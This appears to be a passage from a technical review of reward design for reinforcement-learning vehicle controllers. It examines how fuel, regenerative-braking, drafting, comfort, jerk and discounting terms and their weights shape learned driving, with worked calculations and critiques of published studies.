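Zhong and colleagues report that EcoFollower used 10.42% less fuel than the recorded drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula that imitates human car-following and has no fuel term, used 9.4% less on the same events. Most of EcoFollower's saving is therefore not evidence that the fuel term in its reward works. Zhong and colleagues did not train a version without that term, so even the remaining percentage point could come from the jerk penalty.

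The small lead over the formula might also disappear if fuel were measured per kilometre. At 8 m/s, the difference in average headway means that the formula's car drove about 7 m closer to the leader. Both cars started each event from the recorded position, so the formula's car travelled that much farther, roughly 3% of the distance covered in a 30-second event, while using only 1.2% more fuel per second. This estimate relies on the headways in the table, but Zhong and colleagues describe the formula's headway as longer in one place in the text. They also say that poor starting settings made the formula's car accelerate hard in the first few seconds, so a better-adjusted baseline would probably have used less fuel.

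EcoFollower's clearer advantage is comfort. It used about as much fuel as the formula, with a third of the jerk and a headway close to that of human drivers.

### Braking energy in electric cars

An electric car recovers some energy when it brakes, so the designer has to decide whether the reward should count it. Suppose a 1,500 kg car slows from 25 to 20 m/s and then speeds up again. With 65% recovery and no drag, the manoeuvre uses a net 59 kJ. A reward that counts only the energy used for speeding up penalizes the agent for 169 kJ, nearly three times as much.

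Sabaa and Emam compared a term of each kind in path following:

- control effort: |acceleration| / maximum acceleration
- signed power: (power used − 0.65 × power available from braking) / a scaling constant

The reward function subtracts the chosen term, weighted by 0.3. The first version lowers the agent's reward for braking that would return energy to the battery, while the second raises it. The agent still can't gain net reward by repeatedly speeding up and braking, because each cycle loses 35% of the energy.

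Agents trained with each reward term, both with and without a preview of the path up to 30 m ahead, on a curved 52 m track that ends in a stop. The table gives the energy each agent recovered as a share of the energy it used for driving.

| Controller | Energy recovered | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Control effort, no preview | 9.3% | 0.459 m |
| Control effort, preview | 23.1% | 0.310 m |
| Signed power, no preview | 32.7% | 0.398 m |
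| Signed power, preview | 47.9% | 0.314 m |
| MPC | 59.9% | 0.474 m |

The signed term increased recovery with and without the preview, but the agents being compared differ in more than the sign of the added term. The reward already penalized acceleration with a weight of 0.15. Adding the control-effort term raised the total weight to 0.45, while adding the signed term left it at 0.15. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smaller penalty on braking. A third agent with no added term would have separated the two effects. Each row also comes from a single training run.

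The share of energy recovered is a poor measure of economy. The least accurate controller, a simple geometric steering rule, recovered 25.2 kJ, more than any other, but it used 57.7 kJ for driving. Its net consumption was 32.5 kJ, compared with 25.9 kJ for the best learned policy and 16.8 kJ for MPC.

The force equation suggests that much of the gap between the learned policy and MPC comes from kinetic energy the car still had at the end of the track. Drag and rolling resistance use about 9 kJ over 52 m. The learned policy started with 6.75 kJ of kinetic energy, added 49.8 kJ and removed about 36.7 kJ by braking. That leaves 11 kJ, so the car must have reached the end of the track at nearly 4 m/s. The same calculation for MPC leaves little more than 1 kJ. If the learned policy had finished braking and recovered 65% of the remaining energy, it would have closed more than three quarters of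 the gap. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the car stops in time, which explains why the preview helped so much.

MPC achieved its low consumption without an energy term in its cost function, which penalises squared acceleration and errors in position, heading and speed. It plans five seconds ahead. When Sabaa and Emam varied the weights, one version reached a tracking error of 0.309 m and a net consumption of 20.6 kJ, both lower than the learned policy's. A controller that uses squared acceleration as a crude proxy for energy use but plans well ahead can evidently save more energy than one that scores energy accurately but looks less far ahead.

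A separate test gives the best evidence that the energy term matters. Sabaa and Emam introduced the signed energy term only in the last of five training phases, after the agent had learned to steer and control its speed. The agent trained on the full sequence consumed a net 26.9 kJ, while agents given the same total amount of training on three shorter sequences consumed between 47.5 and 63.7 kJ. Sabaa and Emam credit the order of the phases, but none of the shorter sequences included the last phase, so those agents never trained with the energy term, and no agent had it from the start. Tracking error was also higher with the term, at 0.379 m compared with 0.312 to 0.332 m without it.

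All of these results come from simulations at speeds of up to 8 m/s. At 8 m/s, air drag on the car is 26 N, about a tenth of its value at 25 m/s, so the results are weak evidence about motorway driving.

*PriEco-DRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for recovered energy. It trains a controller for electric buses in a simulation of an Amsterdam road with three sets of traffic lights and 18 stops. Its energy term is −max(*E*, 0) / *E*max, where *E* is the electrical energy the bus uses in one second and *E*max is a scaling constant. When the bus recovers energy, *E* is negative and the term is zero. The term therefore strongly discourages the agent from building up speed it will soon lose, but does not reward it for braking in a way that recovers more energy.

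Sun and colleagues trained three versions with different weights and compared them with buses that followed the Intelligent Driver Model under the same traffic-light control.

| Controller | Weight on energy : time | Total energy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | – | 196.5 kWh | 281 s |
| Time version | 1 : 2 | 246.6 kWh | 190 s |
| Balanced version | 1 : 1 | 215.5 kWh | 220 s |
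| Energy version | 2 : 1 | 185.5 kWh | 238 s |

Only the energy version used less energy than the baseline. It used 5.6% less and also reduced delay. The other two versions used more energy because they reached higher speeds and accelerated harder. The energy version saved the most on the two longest routes, each about 2.8 km, where it used 11% to 15% less energy than the same driving model under ordinary traffic-responsive lights. On two of the routes shorter than 1 km, it used 10% and 17% more.

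Sun and colleagues did not train an agent with a reward that credits energy recovered by braking, so their study doesn't show whether omitting this credit helped or hurt. Omitting it does make the reward safer to use with an uncertain battery model, because an agent can't exploit an overestimate of the recovered energy.

### Saving energy by driving closer

In the examples so far, saving energy requires a flexible and often longer gap, so that the follower can avoid braking. Air drag can instead favor a shorter gap, because a truck close behind another meets less air resistance, and the saving grows as the gap shrinks.

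*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Reinforcement Learning for Heavy-Duty BEVs* (Acquarone, Miretti and colleagues, 2023) includes aerodynamic drag in the reward for a battery-electric truck, using a measured curve that relates the drag coefficient to the distance between two trucks. The drag term falls linearly from 1 at the lowest coefficient in the chosen range to −1 at the highest. Other terms reward low acceleration and jerk. The reward sets no single target gap, so the truck can choose any distance that the safety penalties allow.

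They tried three sets of safety penalties in a simulated motorway drive behind an identical truck:

| Safety penalty applies to | Battery energy saved compared with the lead truck |
|---|---|
| Time gap below 0.5 s | 14.38% |
| Time gap below 0.25 s, or time to collision below 4 s | 18.15% |
| Time to collision below 4 s only | 19.82% |

With the last rule, the average time gap was 0.23 s, or 6.4 m at 100 km/h. Time to collision barely limits the gap in steady driving because it is infinite when both trucks travel at the same speed. All three versions also had lower acceleration and jerk than the lead truck, so the conflict here is mainly between energy and safety.

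All three versions also passed a test in which the lead truck braked at 3 m/s² for 4.5 s, but the simulated trucks exchanged data instantly. If both trucks brake at that rate and the follower starts half a second late, the gap shrinks by 6.75 m, which is more than the 6.4 m available. Acquarone and colleagues doubt that the closest setting is usable with real delays, and they prefer the version with both penalties. Going from the 0.5 s limit to the closest setting increases the energy saving by only 5.4 percentage points.

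The controller's saving relative to the lead truck also includes what any truck would save by following at the same distance. A conventional controller holding a fixed gap of 0.5 s would have been a better baseline.

### Pulse-and-glide driving

A car with a petrol or diesel engine can sometimes save fuel by varying its speed instead of holding it steady. In pulse-and-glide driving, the car accelerates briefly, coasts back down to its starting speed, and repeats. This saves fuel because an engine at light load burns much of its fuel just to keep turning. The engine does more useful work while it runs during the pulse, and it can be switched off during the glide.

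The illustrative petrol car burns 0.61 mL/s at a steady 15 m/s. It can keep the same average speed by repeatedly accelerating from 14 to 16 m/s at 0.5 m/s², which takes 4 s, and coasting back to 14 m/s, which takes about 12.6 s. The work at the wheels is nearly the same as at steady speed. If the engine switches off while the car coasts, it runs only 24% of the time, and average fuel use falls to 0.42 mL/s, a saving of 31%. A real car would save less because restarting the engine and changing gear also use energy. If the engine idles while the car coasts, there is no saving in this simple model.

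An electric motor wastes little energy when lightly loaded, so an electric car gains much less from pulsing (alternating between accelerating and coasting). What the agent learns also depends on the fuel model in the reward. If modelled fuel use rises more and more steeply with acceleration, the reward will favour steady driving, even when the real engine would save fuel by pulsing.

Saving fuel this way worsens both tracking and ride comfort. In this example, acceleration changes by about 0.66 m/s² at the start and end of every pulse, and the distance to a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed varies by about 4 m in each 17-second cycle. A reward with strong tracking and comfort terms would prevent the agent from driving this way.

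## Scoring ride comfort

Pulse-and-glide driving changes the car's acceleration twice in every cycle. People react to several kinds of motion, so the size of the change alone doesn't determine whether a passenger would mind.

A sustained acceleration pushes the passenger into the seat or the seat belt. Jerk determines how suddenly the push arrives, and a very high jerk can feel like a kick. Vibration is rapid shaking, mostly from the road surface, and a speed controller can do little about it. Slow oscillation, with one cycle every 2 to 10 seconds, is common in stop-and-go traffic and can cause motion sickness if it continues for long enough.

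### Weighting vibration by frequency

ISO 2631-1, the international standard for whole-body vibration, gives more weight to the frequencies that bother people most. An engineer records the acceleration at the seat, passes it through a filter that weights each frequency, and takes the root mean square (RMS) of the result. The filter for fore-aft and sideways motion, called W*d*, has these weights:

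| Frequency | 0.1 Hz | 0.2 Hz | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

An oscillation that peaks at 1 m/s² has an unweighted RMS of 0.71 m/s². At 1 Hz the weighted value is about the same, which puts it in the standard's "fairly uncomfortable" range of 0.5 to 1 m/s². The weighted value is 0.18 m/s² at 8 Hz and 0.04 m/s² at 0.1 Hz, both below 0.315 m/s², the upper limit of "not uncomfortable".

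The filter is a poor fit for car-following because it gives low weights to frequencies below 0.5 Hz. A car that brakes steadily for several seconds produces mostly low-frequency acceleration, so the filter removes much of it from the score. The standard has a separate weighting for motion sickness, which covers 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, but it applies to vertical motion.

### Acceleration and jerk terms

Most rewards skip the filter and penalise acceleration, jerk or both at each time step, often squared:

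- squared acceleration: −(acceleration / reference acceleration)²
- squared jerk: −(jerk / reference jerk)²

Hart and colleagues use a reference jerk of 2 m/s³, reasoning that building up a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s² from zero in one second is at the limit of comfort. *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024), a paper on lines of connected vehicles, uses references of 1 m/s² and 1 m/s³ in its comfort measures. The same jerk counts four times as much with the smaller jerk reference, unless the designer lowers the weight to compensate.

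A car that brakes at a constant 3 m/s² has jerk only at the start and end, so a jerk term alone scores most of the manoeuvre as perfectly comfortable. An acceleration term penalises the steady braking, but the penalty is nearly the same whether the braking begins suddenly or gradually.

Suppose a car's acceleration changes by 1 m/s². The jerk is 10 m/s³ if the change takes 0.1 s and 1 m/s³ if it takes 1 s. The table gives the total penalty for each case under three formulas, with a time step of 0.1 s. The last formula is Kumar and colleagues' jerk term, which divides the jerk by the largest value possible in one step and takes the fourth root of the result.

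| Jerk penalty | Change over 0.1 s (one step) | Change over 1 s (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: \|jerk\| / 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared: (jerk / 2)² | 25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth root: (\|jerk\| / 60)^¼ | 0.64 | 3.6 |

Only the squared penalty favours the gradual change. The fourth root penalises it more than five times as heavily as the jolt. Kumar and colleagues also take the square root of acceleration, with a similar effect. It penalises braking at 4 m/s² for one second half as much as braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds, though both reduce speed by 4 m/s. Their trained agents still drove with less jerk than the human drivers in their data, possibly because both penalties rise steeply near zero and so discourage small, unnecessary corrections.

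The length of the time step matters too, because many simulators let acceleration jump to a new value within one step. A jump of 1 m/s² counts as a jerk of 10 m/s³ with steps of 0.1 s and 25 m/s³ with steps of 0.04 s. The squared penalty is 6.25 times as large with the shorter step, so a designer who shortens the time step also has to adjust the jerk term.

With recorded data, small measurement errors can look like jerk. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates longitudinal jerk mainly from three successive speeds:

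jerk ≈ (next speed − 2 × current speed + previous speed) / time step²

An error of only 0.01 m/s in the current speed changes the jerk estimate by 2 m/s³ with time steps of 0.1 s and by 8 m/s³ with time steps of 0.05 s. Researchers therefore smooth the data first, but smoothing can also remove real jolts. Published jerk values are hard to compare unless the smoothing is the same.

### Pass-or-fail limits

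Driving benchmarks often replace these penalties with fixed limits. nuPlan, a benchmark for planning systems built on recorded traffic, checks six quantities. *SimLingo* (2025), which describes a driving model tested under the same limits, lists them:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 2.40 m/s² forward, 4.05 m/s² braking |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
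| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

In the benchmark described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a drive that breaks any of these limits scores zero for comfort. The benchmark then takes a weighted average of comfort, progress and other measures, but a serious failure, such as a collision with a vehicle, sets the whole score to zero.

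NAVSIM, a related benchmark that scores four-second plans, uses a similar check. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give its original formula:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that fails only the comfort check therefore loses one sixth of its score. Comfort failed in just 0.14% of cases across the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated. Training on this score doesn't reward an agent for driving more gently within the limits, or penalize it further for driving more harshly after it breaks one.

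Zhu and colleagues found a small example of this in nuPlan. Reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of the Plan-R1 planner, but average peak longitudinal jerk rose by 0.14 m/s³ when the surrounding traffic did not react to the planner and by 0.21 m/s³ when it did. The comfort result fell by less than 0.01 in both cases.

The limits come from recorded driving by human experts, which may differ from what passengers like. They also depend on where people drive. *Shift & Drift* (2026) raises the jerk limit to 6 m/s³ and the braking limit to 6 m/s² for another set of driving scenarios, because the original limits would have penalised reasonable human driving there. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses a jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³.

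How a benchmark combines its comfort checks can matter as much as the limits themselves. Bench2Drive, which tests driving models on difficult situations in the CARLA simulator, uses nuPlan's limits and reports the share of one-second segments that pass. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that this score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Its correlation with stationary time was 0.97 across eight models. The code is also set for 10 readings per second, although the simulator records 20, and it smooths the data too little. Correcting those errors doesn't fix the score, because a stopped car still passes every check.

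Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose scoring comfort per metre driven, which cuts the correlation to 0.06. This also changes the apparent conflict between comfort and driving well. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.73 between Bench2Drive's comfort and driving scores across twenty methods. With the per-metre score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues no longer detected a strong conflict among models that drove at the same speed. Acceleration and jerk penalties in a reward also favour standing still, although in car-following the tracking term counteracts this bias.

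A designer can also enforce comfort limits by removing harsher actions from the agent's choices. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulator with steering and other traffic. Its unrestricted agents, trained on simple rewards for reaching a goal without colliding or leaving the road, exceeded even the limits for aggressive human driving in well over a quarter of time steps.

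| Limits on the agent's actions | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.7% |
| Normal human driving | 92.7% | 2.3% |

Enforcing the aggressive limits more than tripled the collision rate, though Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the drawback as small. They argue that the unrestricted agents avoided some collisions only through manoeuvres no passenger would accept. That is fair for sudden swerves, but passengers would probably accept very hard braking to prevent a crash. A comfort penalty allows such braking when the safety penalty is large enough, whereas a strict comfort limit needs an exception for emergencies.

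### What passengers report

de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, tested how acceleration and jerk affect comfort directly. They put 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pulses of motion: forward, backward, left and right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³.

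The participants rated each pulse against an average one worth 100, so a pulse that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they matched their own numbers to seven labels from "Excellent" to "Terrible". The typical thresholds for a smooth forward pulse were:

| Label | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | up to 0.89 m/s² |
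| So-so | up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | above 2.12 m/s² |

The thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses, which resemble braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones. On this scale, the "comfortable" deceleration of 2 m/s² that Hart and colleagues use would be very bad, and nuPlan's braking limit is about twice the threshold for terrible braking.

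The labels probably exaggerate the discomfort of ordinary driving. The participants could neither see nor predict the motion, and some said the unpredictability itself was uncomfortable. The threshold for "Terrible" is also an extrapolation, because it is slightly above the strongest pulse in the experiment. The middle of the scale has better support, because a 1976 survey of public transport put the limit for acceptable acceleration between about 1.1 and 1.5 m/s².

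Stronger acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants, but the effect of jerk varied. Twelve participants found pulses with higher jerk less uncomfortable, six found them more uncomfortable, and the other five showed no clear effect. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of jerk and duration, because a smooth pulse with a given peak acceleration gets shorter as its jerk increases. At 1.1 m/s², a pulse with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³ lasts 1.7 s, and one with 15 m/s³ lasts less than half a second. Some participants said the sharpest pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick.

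### Late braking and motion sickness

Passengers can also be uncomfortable when the car is hardly accelerating. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who brakes safely but later than the passenger would. For a moment, the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has noticed the danger.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s. To stop 2 m short of it, a driver who brakes at 1.2 m/s² has to start 96 m away, while one who brakes at 2 m/s² can wait until 58 m. The second driver holds a steady speed for 2.5 s longer, which may frighten a passenger, but the acceleration and jerk penalties are both zero during that time. A tracking term can even reward the car for closing the gap.

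Squared acceleration favours the earlier driver, with a total of 18 over the whole manoeuvre compared with 30 for the later driver, because the earlier driver brakes more gently. These totals reflect how hard each driver brakes and would be the same if the passenger could not see the queue. A safety penalty for a time to collision below 4 s, like the one in EcoFollower, starts only about a tenth of a second before the later driver brakes.

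Hart and colleagues address this more directly with a term that penalises the agent when the deceleration needed to avoid a collision exceeds 2 m/s², partly to encourage early braking. Their printed formula omits a factor of two, so it gives twice the deceleration the car needs. In this example, the penalty therefore starts 112 m from the queue instead of 56 m, which happens to discourage the late braking that the correct formula would allow.

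Frequency-weighted acceleration can also fail to separate a harsh ride from a smooth one. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) applies the ISO 2631-1 filter to a simulated emergency in which one car brakes late and crashes, while another brakes in anticipation. Over the three seconds before the crash, the weighted acceleration was 1.52 m/s² for the late-braking car and 1.42 m/s² for the other. A passenger would surely feel a larger difference than that.

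Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each ride, or observing whether they use the service again, but conclude that it is still unclear exactly what to measure. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025) examine how closeness to other objects, as well as motion, affects people's comfort ratings.

Motion sickness poses almost the opposite problem, because motion that is gentle at every moment can still cause it. Suppose a follower's acceleration oscillates between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s², completing a cycle every five seconds. Its speed varies by only 0.4 m/s either way, and its position by about 0.3 m. The jerk peaks at 0.63 m/s³, so the car stays within every nuPlan limit. Its weighted acceleration under the W*d* filter is 0.09 m/s², well inside the "not uncomfortable" range, and a single pulse of this size would rate "Very good" on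 the scale from de Winkel and colleagues.

The motion-sickness formula in ISO 2631-1 predicts that about 7% of people would vomit after an hour of the ride. This is only a rough estimate because the formula is for vertical motion, but it shows how far the comfort scores can be from the passenger's experience.

A reward computed from a single time step is the same for an isolated slowdown as for the fiftieth in a row. To penalise repeated slowdowns, the designer would have to filter recent acceleration for slow oscillations and add the result to the agent's observations. Motion sickness can take much longer than a minute to develop, and because of discounting, a penalty that comes so late has almost no effect on what the agent learns. Penalising the oscillation itself would therefore work better than penalising the sickness once it develops.

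### How well simple terms match the ratings

The usual terms, acceleration and jerk, take almost no computation, so a designer could accept that they miss some aspects of comfort if they matched passengers' ratings fairly well. The results from de Winkel and colleagues suggest that acceleration does. A simple model based on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape, fitted separately to each person, explained 75% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while the ISO vibration measure explained only 24%.

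Rewards usually sum squared acceleration over time, which is closer to RMS acceleration than to the peak. When de Winkel and colleagues replaced peak acceleration with RMS acceleration in their model, it explained 57% of the variance. An acceleration penalty is therefore a reasonable approximation of discomfort, at least for pulses of up to 2.5 s. Those were the longest in the experiment, and braking for a queue can take several times as long.

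The evidence for a jerk penalty is weaker. In an experiment, de Winkel and colleagues found that jerk had only a small effect on discomfort, and for most of the participants who showed an effect, higher jerk meant less discomfort. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence of a strong link between jerk and ride quality, and conclude that a reward should reduce high jerk.

A jerk penalty can still be useful because a learned controller can produce far more jerk than the participants felt. An agent that switches from braking at 3 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s² in 0.1 s produces a jerk of 60 m/s³, four times the highest value in the experiment. De Winkel and colleagues did not test such abrupt changes and leave open whether they increase discomfort.

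The case is much weaker for small differences between controllers that are already smooth. EcoFollower drove with little more than half the jerk of human drivers, but Zhong and colleagues did not ask passengers to rate the ride. The experiment by de Winkel and colleagues gives little reason to expect that passengers would notice the difference.

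## Adding the terms together: what a weight does

The scores for tracking, fuel and comfort come in different units, and adding metres to millilitres makes no sense until something converts them. The weights do this. Take a reward with two squared terms:

*r* = −(1 × gap error² + 80 × acceleration²)

Under this reward, cutting the mean squared acceleration by 1 (m/s²)² improves the score as long as the mean squared gap error rises by less than 80 m². The weight sets this trade-off. Only the ratio of the weights determines which way of driving scores best, so weights of 2 and 160 describe the same preferences. The overall size of the reward can still affect how well a network trains.

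### Equal weights, unequal influence

A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term varies between the ways the agent could drive, so a term with a large weight can still have little effect. In a drive of fixed duration, for example, the fuel the engine burns just to keep running adds the same penalty however the agent drives, so it doesn't affect how the agent learns to drive.

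Two published jerk terms show how misleading a weight can be on its own:

| | Hart and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk term | (jerk / 2)² | jerk² / 3600 |
| Value at 2 m/s³ | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Weight | 0.004 | 1 |
| Penalty after weighting | 0.004 | 0.0011 |
| Highest tracking reward after weighting | 0.5 | 0.659 |

Before weighting, the jerk term of Hart and colleagues is 900 times that of Shi and colleagues. Judging by the weights alone, jerk would seem to count 250 times as much for Shi and colleagues. After the terms are multiplied by their weights, the penalty of Hart and colleagues is 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues, and nearly five times as large relative to the best possible tracking reward.

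Shi and colleagues divided the squared jerk by 3600, the square of the largest jerk their car can produce in one step (60 m/s³), so that the jerk term would run from −1 to 0, a similar range to the others. But their learned controllers averaged a jerk of only about 0.2 m/s³ on the closed loop where they trained, which gives a penalty of 0.00001. The penalty for letting the headway drift from 1.26 to 2 s is 0.28. Jerk would have to reach about 32 m/s³ to be penalized as much, so the jerk term has almost no effect in ordinary driving. The controllers still drove smoothly, probably because holding a steady headway seldom requires abrupt changes in acceleration.

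Zhong and colleagues set all four weights in EcoFollower to 1 for "equal importance". Equal weights don't make the terms equally important, because a term's importance also depends on its unit. EcoFollower's average fuel use of 0.86 mL/s equals 3.1 litres per hour, so with a weight of 1, the fuel penalty is 3.6 times as large when fuel use is measured in litres per hour.

Zhong and colleagues don't write out how they scale the fuel and jerk terms, but headway evidently provides nearly all of the reward. The average reward in training settles at around 0.6 per step, and the headway term can contribute at most 0.66 if it uses the same curve as Shi and colleagues. The slightly different curve in Zhong and colleagues' paper is probably a misprint, because it peaks at 0.56, below the reported reward. If the other three terms are all penalties, together they subtract less than 0.1, whereas fuel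 in millilitres per second would subtract 0.86 by itself.

### Choosing what to divide by

Dividing each term by a reference value before adding removes the units. The designer can divide by the largest possible value, as Shi and colleagues do, by the largest value that seems tolerable, or by the typical value for a reasonable driver. Each option changes the size of the penalty, so choosing a reference value also sets the term's weight.

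The MPC that Tayab and colleagues use as a baseline has no explicit weights. It divides the gap error by 15 m and the jerk by 60 m/s³, then squares both. These divisors act as weights, so one metre of gap error adds the same penalty as a jerk of 4 m/s³.

Some formulas depend on the unit in a less obvious way. Tayab and colleagues propose an energy score of 1 / (1 + *E*), where *E* is the energy used in "kilowatt-hours (kWh) or equivalent units". The score always lies between 0 and 1. If a short drive uses 0.1 kWh, saving 5% raises the score by 0.004. In kilojoules, *E* is 360 for the same drive, and the same saving raises the score by only 0.00015.

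Dividing each term by its typical value comes closest to giving the terms equal influence. But these values change as the agent learns, and it isn't clear why ride comfort and fuel economy should have exactly equal influence.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader's speed swings between 23 and 27 m/s, with one cycle every 20 s, and the desired gap is 5 m plus 1.5 s times the follower's speed.

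One follower copies the leader's speed exactly. The actual gap stays at 42.5 m while the desired gap swings by 3 m either way. The mean squared gap error is 4.5 m² and the mean squared acceleration is 0.197 (m/s²)².

Another follower holds a steady 25 m/s. Its desired gap stays at 42.5 m, and the actual gap varies by up to 6.4 m either side of that. The mean squared gap error is 20.3 m², and its acceleration is zero.

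The steady follower has 15.8 m² more squared gap error and 0.197 (m/s²)² less squared acceleration. It scores better only if the acceleration weight is more than about 80 times the gap weight (15.8 / 0.197). If the designer first divides gap errors by 10 m and accelerations by 2 m/s², the break-even ratio falls to about 3.2. Both ratios represent the same preference, although 80 seems to favor comfort much more strongly than 3.2 does.

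An agent can also drive in ways between these two. The table gives the best steady response to this leader for several weights, with the gap weight fixed at 1 and no rescaling.

| Acceleration weight | Swing in follower's speed | Mean squared gap error | Mean squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.81 m/s | 0 | 0.162 |
| 1 | ±1.80 m/s | 0.001 | 0.159 |
| 25 | ±1.51 m/s | 0.56 | 0.112 |
| 80 | ±1.10 m/s | 3.1 | 0.060 |
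| 800 | ±0.25 m/s | 15.1 | 0.003 |

The behaviour changes so gradually that only large changes in the weight have a visible effect. Raising the weight from 1 to 25 reduces the swing by only a sixth. Equal weights amount to a weight of 25 after the division by 10 m and 2 m/s². At a weight of 80, the two simple followers both have a penalty of 20.3, while the best response has a penalty of only 7.9. A follower that lags slightly behind the leader's changes can hold the desired gap perfectly with less acceleration than one that copies the leader.

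The result also depends on the traffic. The break-even weight drops from 80 to 0.7 if the leader's cycle takes 10 s, and rises to about 8,100 if the cycle takes 60 s. With the weight fixed at 80, the best follower varies its speed by only 0.2 m/s in the 10 s cycle but copies nearly all of the leader's variation in the 60 s cycle. This is sensible driving, but a designer who chooses a weight in one kind of traffic may get a different driving style in another.

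### Discounting hides slow savings

The discount factor acts like another set of weights, because it reduces the value of anything that pays off late. A rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks is:

horizon = time step / (1 − discount factor)

The ACC controller of Lin and colleagues uses a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, which gives a horizon of 10 s. Hart and colleagues use a factor of 0.95 with the same step, which gives 2 s. A factor of 0.99 with steps of 1 s gives 100 s. The table shows how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

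| Discount factor and time step | 5 s ahead | 10 s ahead | 30 s ahead | 60 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.1 s | 8% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99, 0.1 s | 61% | 37% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.99, 1 s | 95% | 90% | 74% | 55% |

Suppose that dropping back from the leader reduces the agent's tracking reward by 10 points now but avoids a 50-point fuel penalty when the leader brakes 20 s later. Without discounting, dropping back gains the agent 40 points. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s, the avoided penalty counts for only 6.7 points, so dropping back loses 3.3 points and the agent learns to stay close.

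A larger fuel weight is a poor remedy. It would have to be about 7.5 times as large to restore the value of a saving 20 s away, and fuel burned in the next second would then count 7.5 times as much as it should. Raising the discount factor to 0.998 works better because the saving then counts for 33.5 points, so dropping back increases the return. But with a longer horizon, the return depends on more of the leader's behavior and is harder for the critic to estimate.

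The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by basing a reward term on a prediction. Hart and colleagues' agent starts braking about 70 m behind a stationary car, although stopping takes much longer than the agent's 2 s horizon. Its safety term depends on the deceleration the car will need, so the penalty starts well before the car is in danger. The usual fuel terms, however, count only the fuel the car is burning at that moment.

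### A truck with a reward in euros

*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2024) describes the clearest experiment on weights, a simulation of a 40-tonne electric truck driving 2.2 km of motorway among 15 cars. The agent chooses a time gap of 1, 2 or 3 s, changes its desired speed by 1 m/s, or changes lane. A conventional car-following formula then calculates the acceleration.

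The reward is in euros. Electricity costs €0.50 per kWh and the driver costs €50 per hour. A collision, a near-collision or leaving the road costs €1,000, and a lane change costs €0.10. The truck earns €2.78 on arrival, which is the €2.32 cost of an ideal trip at 22 m/s plus 20% profit. An episode ends after 500 steps if the truck hasn't arrived.

Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arrival by three different weights:

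| Weight on arrival | Reached the target | Crashed or left the road | Average speed | Energy and driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.4 m/s | €6.88 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.6 m/s | €6.91 |
| 36 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 18.2 m/s | €3.58 |

With realistic prices, the truck crawled along the motorway until time ran out. A weight of 36 makes arrival worth about €100. At that weight, the truck drove normally and cost less to run than the simulator's driver model, at €3.85.

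The crawling agent did badly even by the prices it was trained on. It lost about €37 per trip on average, counting the real payment of €2.78, the running costs and €1,000 per crash. By the same calculation, the agent trained with the weight of 36 lost €9, even though that weight doesn't match the real payment. These sums leave out near-collisions and lane changes because Pathare and colleagues don't report how often they happened.

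Discounting explains part of this. The discount factor is 0.99 and a step normally lasts 1 s, so paying the driver for 500 s costs €6.94, or €1.38 after discounting. If the truck starts from near rest, as its energy use suggests, getting up to speed costs roughly €0.90 almost at once. The payment on arrival comes about two minutes later and counts for 28% of its value, or €0.78. By this estimate, driving normally and crawling both lose about €1.50 after discounting, even before counting any crash.

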